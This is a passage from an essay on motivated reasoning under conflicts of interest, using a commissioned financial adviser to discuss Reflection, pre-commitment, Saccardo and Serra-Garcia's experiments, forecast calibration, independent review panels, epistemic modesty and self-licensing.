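In the version Tarsney mainly discusses, people should average the value of each option over their beliefs about the facts and about what is valuable, but not over rival decision rules. The adviser would give moving a score of 6 and stay, and her 0.3 credence in follow-the-favourite would not affect her choice. She might reasonably complain that Tarsney takes her moral doubts seriously but ignores her doubts about decision rules. Tarsney replies that a belief about which choice is rational need not be a belief about what counts for or against the choice itself. If the adviser thinks moving would be irrational, for example, she hasn't yet identified anything bad about the new job.

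This ends the regress of rules more simply than an infinite series does, but the principle still depends on the adviser's own beliefs. She estimated the chance that the move would go well at 0.6. If her estimate were 0.75, moving would score 7.5 and she should take the job.

### Where the weights come from

The repeated calculation uses the adviser's figures in the same way, and it depends heavily on how she divides her credence between the two rules. If she gives the averaging rule a weight of $p$, where $p$ is more than 0.5, the score for moving settles at

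$$\frac{6 + 10(1-p)}{2-p}$$

This score is above 7 if $p$ is less than two-thirds and below 7 if it is more. With a weight of 0.7 she stays, but with 0.65 the score is 7.04 and she moves. That difference of 0.05 is smaller than the one preparation produced between the debaters' two sides.

The commission gives her a reason to prefer the higher weight. If she worked out the two scores before she settled on her weights, she already knew which rule would let her keep her income. Even without cheating, she could have found the arguments for averaging a little more convincing than she would have on a salary.

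Going up more levels doesn't correct this. As with Hume's corrections, each further step matters less than the one before, so the first use of the weights has the most influence. Suppose she would have chosen a weight of 0.65 without the commission. If she used 0.65 the first time and 0.7 at every later level, moving would settle at 7.08 and she would take the job. If she uses 0.7 from the beginning, it settles at 6.92 and she stays on commission, even though her calculation includes her doubts about decision rules at every level.

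## What outside checks and advance commitments can do

The adviser chose her weights for the two decision rules after seeing which rule would let her keep her income. If she had written the weights down before working out the scores, she wouldn't have known which weights suited her. Several safeguards use this idea by giving a judgement to someone the incentive doesn't affect, or doesn't affect yet, such as her own earlier self.

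### Ulysses and the Reflection principle

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, but he expects that once he hears the song, he will believe it would bring peace and happiness.

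This looks like good sense, but it seems to break a principle that van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends. *Reflection* resembles Self-Respect, except that it concerns a person's later credence. If $P_t$ is your credence at some later time, then

$$P(A \mid P_t(A)=x) = x$$

Supposing you will be 0.8 confident tomorrow that it will rain at the weekend, you should be 0.8 confident of it today. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes this as treating your future self as an expert.

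Van Fraassen argues for the principle with the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster's own procedures imply that he will announce less than 20 per cent in the morning, whatever data arrive overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast. People who plan to update by the usual rules of conditional probability avoid this fault automatically. Before the adviser checked her clients' returns, for example, her credence that her judgement was sound was 0.7. She had a 0.62 chance of passing the check, which would raise that credence to 0.90, and a 0.38 chance of failing, which would lower it to 0.37. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is also 0.7.

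If Ulysses followed Reflection, he would have to start believing that happiness lay on the rocks before he heard the song. Critics conclude that he should break the principle. Van Fraassen replies that if the song overpowers Ulysses, what he shouts from the mast no more expresses his opinions than words he mutters in his sleep, so the principle doesn't apply. If he can still think, he should commit himself now to thinking well. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and that he will have this deficiency for five years. The scientist should say that, now he knows, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than predict his conversion as he might predict that his hair will turn grey.

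This asks too much of someone in the adviser's position. A commission doesn't stop her from thinking, and a warning gives her little protection, since debaters go on persuading themselves in a community that knows about the effect. Suppose she is still a trainee, with a credence of 0.5 in the fund. She will study it after she starts to earn commission, and she expects to be 0.90 confident in whatever she concludes. If there is a 0.3 chance that the commission will motivate her, the earlier model gives her a 0.65 chance of concluding in the fund's favour. The average of her possible later credences in the fund is then

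$$0.65 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.1 = 0.62$$

Reflection would require her to move from 0.5 to 0.62 today, though she has learned nothing about the fund. She should stay at 0.5 and treat the extra 0.12 as the effect she expects the commission to have on her confidence. Her current credence in the fund, conditional on her later being 0.90 confident in it, should be only 0.72. This is coherent because she doesn't yet hold the credence she distrusts.

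The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting Reflection to changes of mind that the person herself considers reasonable. Van Fraassen thinks the principle doesn't need this limit, but the limited version suits the trainee better because it lets her trust what she will learn from evidence and discount the commission's influence on her opinion.

She can also bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did. Before her first commission, she could ask the firm to let a salaried analyst veto any fund that pays her more than the average. She can judge this rule better as a trainee than she will ten years later, because it hasn't cost her anything yet. But she already wants the job, and she knows less about funds than she will later. If the rule allows exceptions, she will have to judge them while earning commission, but without exceptions she will sometimes have to give up the best fund. Ulysses had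 an easier problem, since he knew when the danger would end and his crew couldn't hear the song.

### Seeing the product before the commission

The adviser can't return to the time before her first commission, but she can still assess each new fund before she learns what it pays her. In online experiments with 9,323 participants who played advisers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*) tested whether this helps and whether people want it.

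Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about either. Product A was an urn with three balls worth \$2 and two worth nothing, so it paid \$1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be a good urn, with four \$2 balls out of five, or a bad one, with two out of five. The adviser saw one ball drawn from B. If it was worth \$2, the chance that B was good rose to two-thirds and B's average payment rose to \$1.33, so B was better for the client. If it was worthless, B's average payment fell to \$1.00, so A was better. The adviser also earned 15 cents for recommending one particular product, which was often the wrong one for the client.

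All the advisers knew both the commission and the ball before making a recommendation, and only the order varied. In the first experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia assigned the order at random. When the commission conflicted with the ball, 79 per cent of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, against 62 per cent of those who saw the ball first. When there was no conflict, the order made no reliable difference. In a further test, advisers who saw both facts on the same screen behaved like those who saw the commission first. A firm would therefore probably gain nothing by printing the commission beside the fund's past returns. It would need to have the adviser form a view of the fund before showing her the commission.

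The main experiment let advisers choose whether to see their commission or the ball first. When the choice was free, 55 per cent of ordinary participants asked to see the commission first, as did 45 per cent of a group who said they worked in finance or law. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then charged 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one order or the other. Forty-one per cent of one group paid to see the commission first, and 30 per cent of another paid to see the ball first. Many of those who chose the ball first said they wanted to limit their own bias. In a later task, they were also more likely to choose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice.

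Advisers got the order they asked for only three times in four, which lets us separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each one. Among advisers who got their choice, those who had chosen to see the commission first were 19.5 percentage points more likely to give self-serving advice than those who had chosen to see the ball first. Among advisers who didn't get their choice, the two groups gave self-serving advice equally often. So wanting to avoid the commission's influence did not protect advisers who had to see it first. The commission also biased those who had deliberately chosen to see it first.

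Some advisers may have knowingly taken the money rather than deceived themselves. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked advisers how likely B was to be the bad urn, and measured how far the ball had moved their beliefs, on a scale where 1 is the correct response. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, the response was 0.38 when the ball agreed with the commission and 0.31 when it didn't. Their beliefs leaned only slightly towards the commission, so much of the bad advice was probably deliberate.

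This safeguard is easy for the adviser to use, but it may not change her recommendation. In the experiment, most people who saw the ball first still recommended the option that paid them, and she can often guess that an expensive fund pays well. The safeguard also depends on her choosing to use it. People who made more selfish choices in a separate task were more likely to ask for the commission first, so a voluntary scheme would miss many of those who most need it. Her firm could instead hide the commission from all its advisers until they had filed a written assessment.

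### Scoring written forecasts

That assessment would also give her something to check later. If she writes that a fund has a 0.9 chance of beating a particular tracker fund over three years, it will either do so or not, and with a written record she can't later believe she was more cautious than she was. After enough forecasts she can measure her *calibration*, or how closely her confidence matches her success rate. If she is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the claims she holds at 0.9 will turn out to be true.

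Calibration alone is a poor measure, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. Van Fraassen points out that we also want forecasts to be informative. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who gives rain a 0.5 chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in telling wet days from dry ones. The debaters' prizes were based on squared error, which penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts. This forecaster's average squared error is 0.25, while one who says either 0.9 or 0.1, and is right nine times in ten, has an average of 0.09.

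The adviser needs many forecasts to learn whether she is well calibrated. If she makes ten at 0.9, about nine should come true if she is well calibrated and about seven if her real success rate is 0.72, but luck could easily produce that difference. Over a hundred forecasts, the expected numbers are 90 and 72, and luck could hardly explain the gap. However, a hundred forecasts about funds that rise and fall with the same market provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. She also has to choose questions she could get wrong, because she would learn nothing from a test she could not fail, as with her review of old files by feel.

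Nobody can check whether she would have believed in the fund without the commission, which is the question that troubles her most. Nor will any event settle whether small savers are better off with commission than with fees, or whether she has spent her career well. She can get closer to answering the first question by making forecasts about both funds that pay her and funds that don't. Suppose the forecasts to which she assigns a probability of 0.9 come true 88 per cent of the time for funds that pay her nothing and 72 per cent of the time for funds that pay her. The funds that pay her may be harder to predict, so she would need to compare similar funds. If the gap remained, she would have evidence beyond introspection of how commission affects her judgement. But that evidence would be about her forecasts in general, and her belief in this fund might still be an exception.

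### Choosing whom to answer to

When no event will settle a question, the adviser can ask other people to judge her reasoning. Habryka's essay *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* describes a trade-off in choosing them. A very large audience can hold someone only to simple standards that everyone shares. Habryka thinks many well-meaning organisations make the mistake of answering to "the public". When people misunderstand a statement, the organisation says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until it speaks only through a public relations department. In a group that is too small or too like-minded, too few people watch closely enough to notice when someone's actions don't match their stated beliefs.

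Habryka recommends answering to a small group of trusted people who look closely at what one does, and whose own work a wider audience can see. Auditors and charity boards are common examples. If the adviser answered to all her clients, most would judge her by last year's returns, and she would learn to recommend whatever was easiest to defend. If she answered only to her colleagues, she would be judged by people who sell the same fund. A panel of three outsiders who read her assessments and publish their findings would be better than either.

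Answering to a panel also gives her a new incentive to stick to her stated principles. Habryka warns that people who suffer for every departure from their principles will hold on to them long after the evidence has turned against them. A panel that criticised her for inconsistency whenever she changed her mind about a fund would make her slower to admit mistakes. One reader of the essay suggested treating an announced change of principle much more gently than a silent one, which would remove some of this pressure.

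### Why the checkers must be independent

Suppose each member of the panel is right about funds 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A majority vote of five such people would be right 94.2 per cent of the time. But if the three always err together, for example because they all rely on the same magazine, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and two of them add nothing. If they copy the magazine on half of all questions and think separately about the rest, the figure is 84.8 per cent.

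The adviser can destroy the gain completely through the way she picks the panel. Suppose she is 0.72 confident in the fund after allowing for her commission, and the outsiders' errors are independent of hers and of each other's. An outsider is four times as likely to approve the fund if it is the best choice as if it isn't. Her credence should then depend on how she found the people who agree with her:

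| How she chose | What they said | Her credence in the fund should be |
|---|---|---|
| Three names, without knowing their views | All three agree | 0.99 |
| Three names, without knowing their views | One agrees, two disagree | 0.39 |
| Three people she already knew to agree | All three agree | 0.72 |
| Kept asking until three had agreed | Three agree, seven disagree | 0.01 |

In the third row, she could have found three supporters whether or not the fund was good, so their agreement is no evidence about the fund, however able they are. In the last row she has overwhelming evidence against the fund, but if she forgets the seven who disagreed, she will think she is in the first row. She may forget them without being dishonest, simply because she decided that they didn't understand funds.

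She can guard against this by asking someone else to draw the names, or by setting the qualifications before she knows anyone's opinion. Either way, she then reports every answer. She still has to decide which qualifications count, though. If she requires ten years' experience selling managed funds, she will select people who agree with her, even if she hasn't asked their opinions.

Even well-chosen checkers can lose their independence by deferring to each other out of politeness. Suppose three analysts would privately give the fund credences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.53. The first announces 0.8. The second, out of respect for the first, averages that with 0.4 and announces 0.6. The third averages both announced figures with a private view of 0.4 and also announces 0.6, which counts the first analyst's opinion one and a half times. The remedy is for each analyst to write down a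 private impression before anyone speaks, and to keep it separate from the credence they settle on after hearing the others.

### How far to defer

Supporters of *epistemic modesty* would have the adviser treat her own view as one among those of everyone equally well placed to judge, and defer to those who are better placed. They can appeal to Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. So if real people who started from the same probabilities keep disagreeing under these conditions, at least one of them has made a mistake, and neither can simply assume that it was the other. To go against the experts with good reason, the adviser would need to think that she can tell when they are wrong, not just that they sometimes are.

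Yudkowsky rejects modesty as a general policy. He argues that people should use all their evidence, including evidence about how they reason, so someone who has practised making forecasts and studied common errors shouldn't expect only the average accuracy of everyone who thinks their own methods are good, cranks included. A crank could say the same things about himself, but Yudkowsky thinks that cranks can misuse any advice, and that trying to prevent this produces bad advice. He adds that a consistently modest person would have to give considerable credence to God's existence, because most people believe in God. Modest atheists who refuse to do so are relying on their own reasoning against the majority.

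He does recommend listening to some people. He once spent about two months writing a script for a class on sunk costs, the money or effort that people can't recover and should therefore disregard. A colleague, Anna Salamon, had heard his reasons and still thought they should improvise a class and see what happened. The script failed. He had often been wrong before, but this time he had also been wrong about which of them was the better judge of the dispute. Afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his arguments.

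Supporters of modesty can answer the point about God by saying that they defer to people who have thought well about a question, rather than to the majority. But they need their own judgement to decide who has thought well. Many able people also reject modesty, so its supporters face the same difficulty that led Elga to exempt the conciliatory rule from itself.

Yudkowsky's strongest argument, that we should use all the evidence, doesn't favour the adviser, because the most relevant thing she knows about her own reasoning is that someone pays her to reach one conclusion. Modesty doesn't help her either. If she defers to the majority of her profession, she will defer to people who earn the same commissions and, if they resemble the Canadian advisers, hold the same mistaken belief in active management. Before she counts experts' opinions, she has to consider what each expert gains by holding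 theirs.

### Judging experts by their incentives

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Justin McBrayer argued that a speaker's incentives can matter more than the speaker's expertise. A used-car salesman's knowledge of cars, for example, makes him more dangerous because he can use it to mislead a buyer. According to Brecka (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest*, McBrayer recommends trusting people more when their incentives align with our aim of learning the truth, and less when they conflict with it.

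McBrayer also holds that merely believing that a speaker has a conflict of interest gives the hearer a reason to trust the speaker less. Brecka finds this too generous to careless hearers. Suppose you meet a man on a car lot and decide, on no evidence, that he works there. He doesn't, and he has nothing to gain from what he tells you about the brakes. Brecka thinks your belief doesn't require you to trust him less, and that you would have no excuse for doing so. Now suppose the man is plainly a salesman, but you ignore the signs because you like to think well of people. You ought to trust him less even though you don't believe he has a conflict of interest. Brecka tentatively suggests that a conflict of interest requires us to lower our trust exactly when we are in a position to know about it.

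The adviser has a reason to prefer Brecka's version. When an academic criticises managed funds, the adviser would be glad to learn that a company selling tracker funds pays for the research. If believing in such a payment were enough, she could weaken any critic's case by becoming suspicious. Brecka's rule requires her to find out whether the payment exists. The rule's drawback is that people can't always tell whether they are in a position to know something. On Brecka's view, a hearer with excellent but misleading evidence of a conflict would have an excuse for distrust but no duty to distrust.

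People seem to be fairly good at this kind of judgement when they know the facts. Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, asked 626 Americans to imagine that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card. The recommender would receive nothing, \$10, \$100 or \$1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants thought less of the card as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when the recommendation came from someone who cared about them. They responded similarly to stories about houses and medicines.

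Oktar and colleagues compared these answers with a model in which the speaker weighs the listener's reward $R_L$ against their own reward $R_S$:

$$\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda)R_S$$

Here $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone entirely selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. The listener infers from the recommendation how good the card probably is. In this experiment a much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, fitted the answers slightly better. A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from the simple rule. The speaker now had to split the bonus equally with the listener, and the other stories linked their rewards in similar ways. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more, which the model predicted and the simple rule didn't. So the participants were considering whose interests the incentive served, not just distrusting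 anyone who was paid.

The model doesn't fit the adviser's case, because it assumes that speakers know what is good for the listener and only decide whether to act on it. A speaker with a $\lambda$ of 1 would then give perfectly good advice however large the commission. But the adviser may care only about her clients and still mislead them, because the commission has affected her opinion of what is good for them. Clients who like her will probably discount her advice too little, since her kindness doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. She will make the same error about herself if she rightly finds her motives good and concludes that the commission can't matter.

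### When care becomes a licence

An adviser who hides commissions from herself, keeps a record of her forecasts and answers to a panel has good reason to think of herself as careful. DiPaolo (2021), in *I'm, like, a very smart person*, argues that this thought is a risk. *Self-licensing* happens when someone does a questionable thing because she believes that her credentials make it acceptable for a person like her, rather than a lapse she has earned the right to.

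DiPaolo's examples include a scientist who is about to choose between job applicants. He knows that hiding their names is one of the best protections against bias, but he doesn't bother, because he has been trained to weigh evidence objectively. That training hasn't made him unbiased. In another example, an agnostic studies religion with an open mind, comes to believe in God and becomes famous for how fairly he approached the question. He then starts to dismiss his critics without reading them, and he doesn't think this is closed-minded because he is known for being open-minded.

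In both cases the flattering evidence was true, at least at first, and the damage came from what the person inferred from it. DiPaolo concludes that fallible people may sometimes be better off without accurate evidence of their own virtues. The argument doesn't address how often this happens. Psychologists have reported that good deeds can make people more willing to behave badly afterwards, but DiPaolo deliberately doesn't rely on those findings because many results in psychology have failed to replicate.

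Suppose the adviser's chance of being motivated is 0.3, but after a year of careful checks she puts it at 0.05. She will be 0.86 confident in her next convenient conclusion when she should be at 0.72, and she may skip the panel because she no longer seems to need it. Her reflection would then have left her clients worse off. Reaching an unwelcome conclusion can have the same effect. If she once gave up a fund that paid her well, she may cite this for years as proof of her independence, although it showed at most that she wasn't motivated that time.

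Other people can exploit this weakness. DiPaolo describes a reverse form of gaslighting, in which a manipulator inflates people's trust in themselves so that they will stop listening to anyone better informed. (Ordinary gaslighting makes people doubt their own minds so that they will depend on the gaslighter.) For example, a firm that wanted its advisers to ignore research on commissions could praise their independence of mind and give them certificates for completing a course on bias.

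The best protection is probably to make the safeguards routine, so that the adviser doesn't decide each time whether she needs them. If the firm hides every commission until she has filed her assessment, and sends every tenth file to the panel regardless of who wrote it, she can't skip either check just because she believes she is objective. She could still persuade the firm to drop these rules, and after several years without a complaint from the panel, she would have a good argument.
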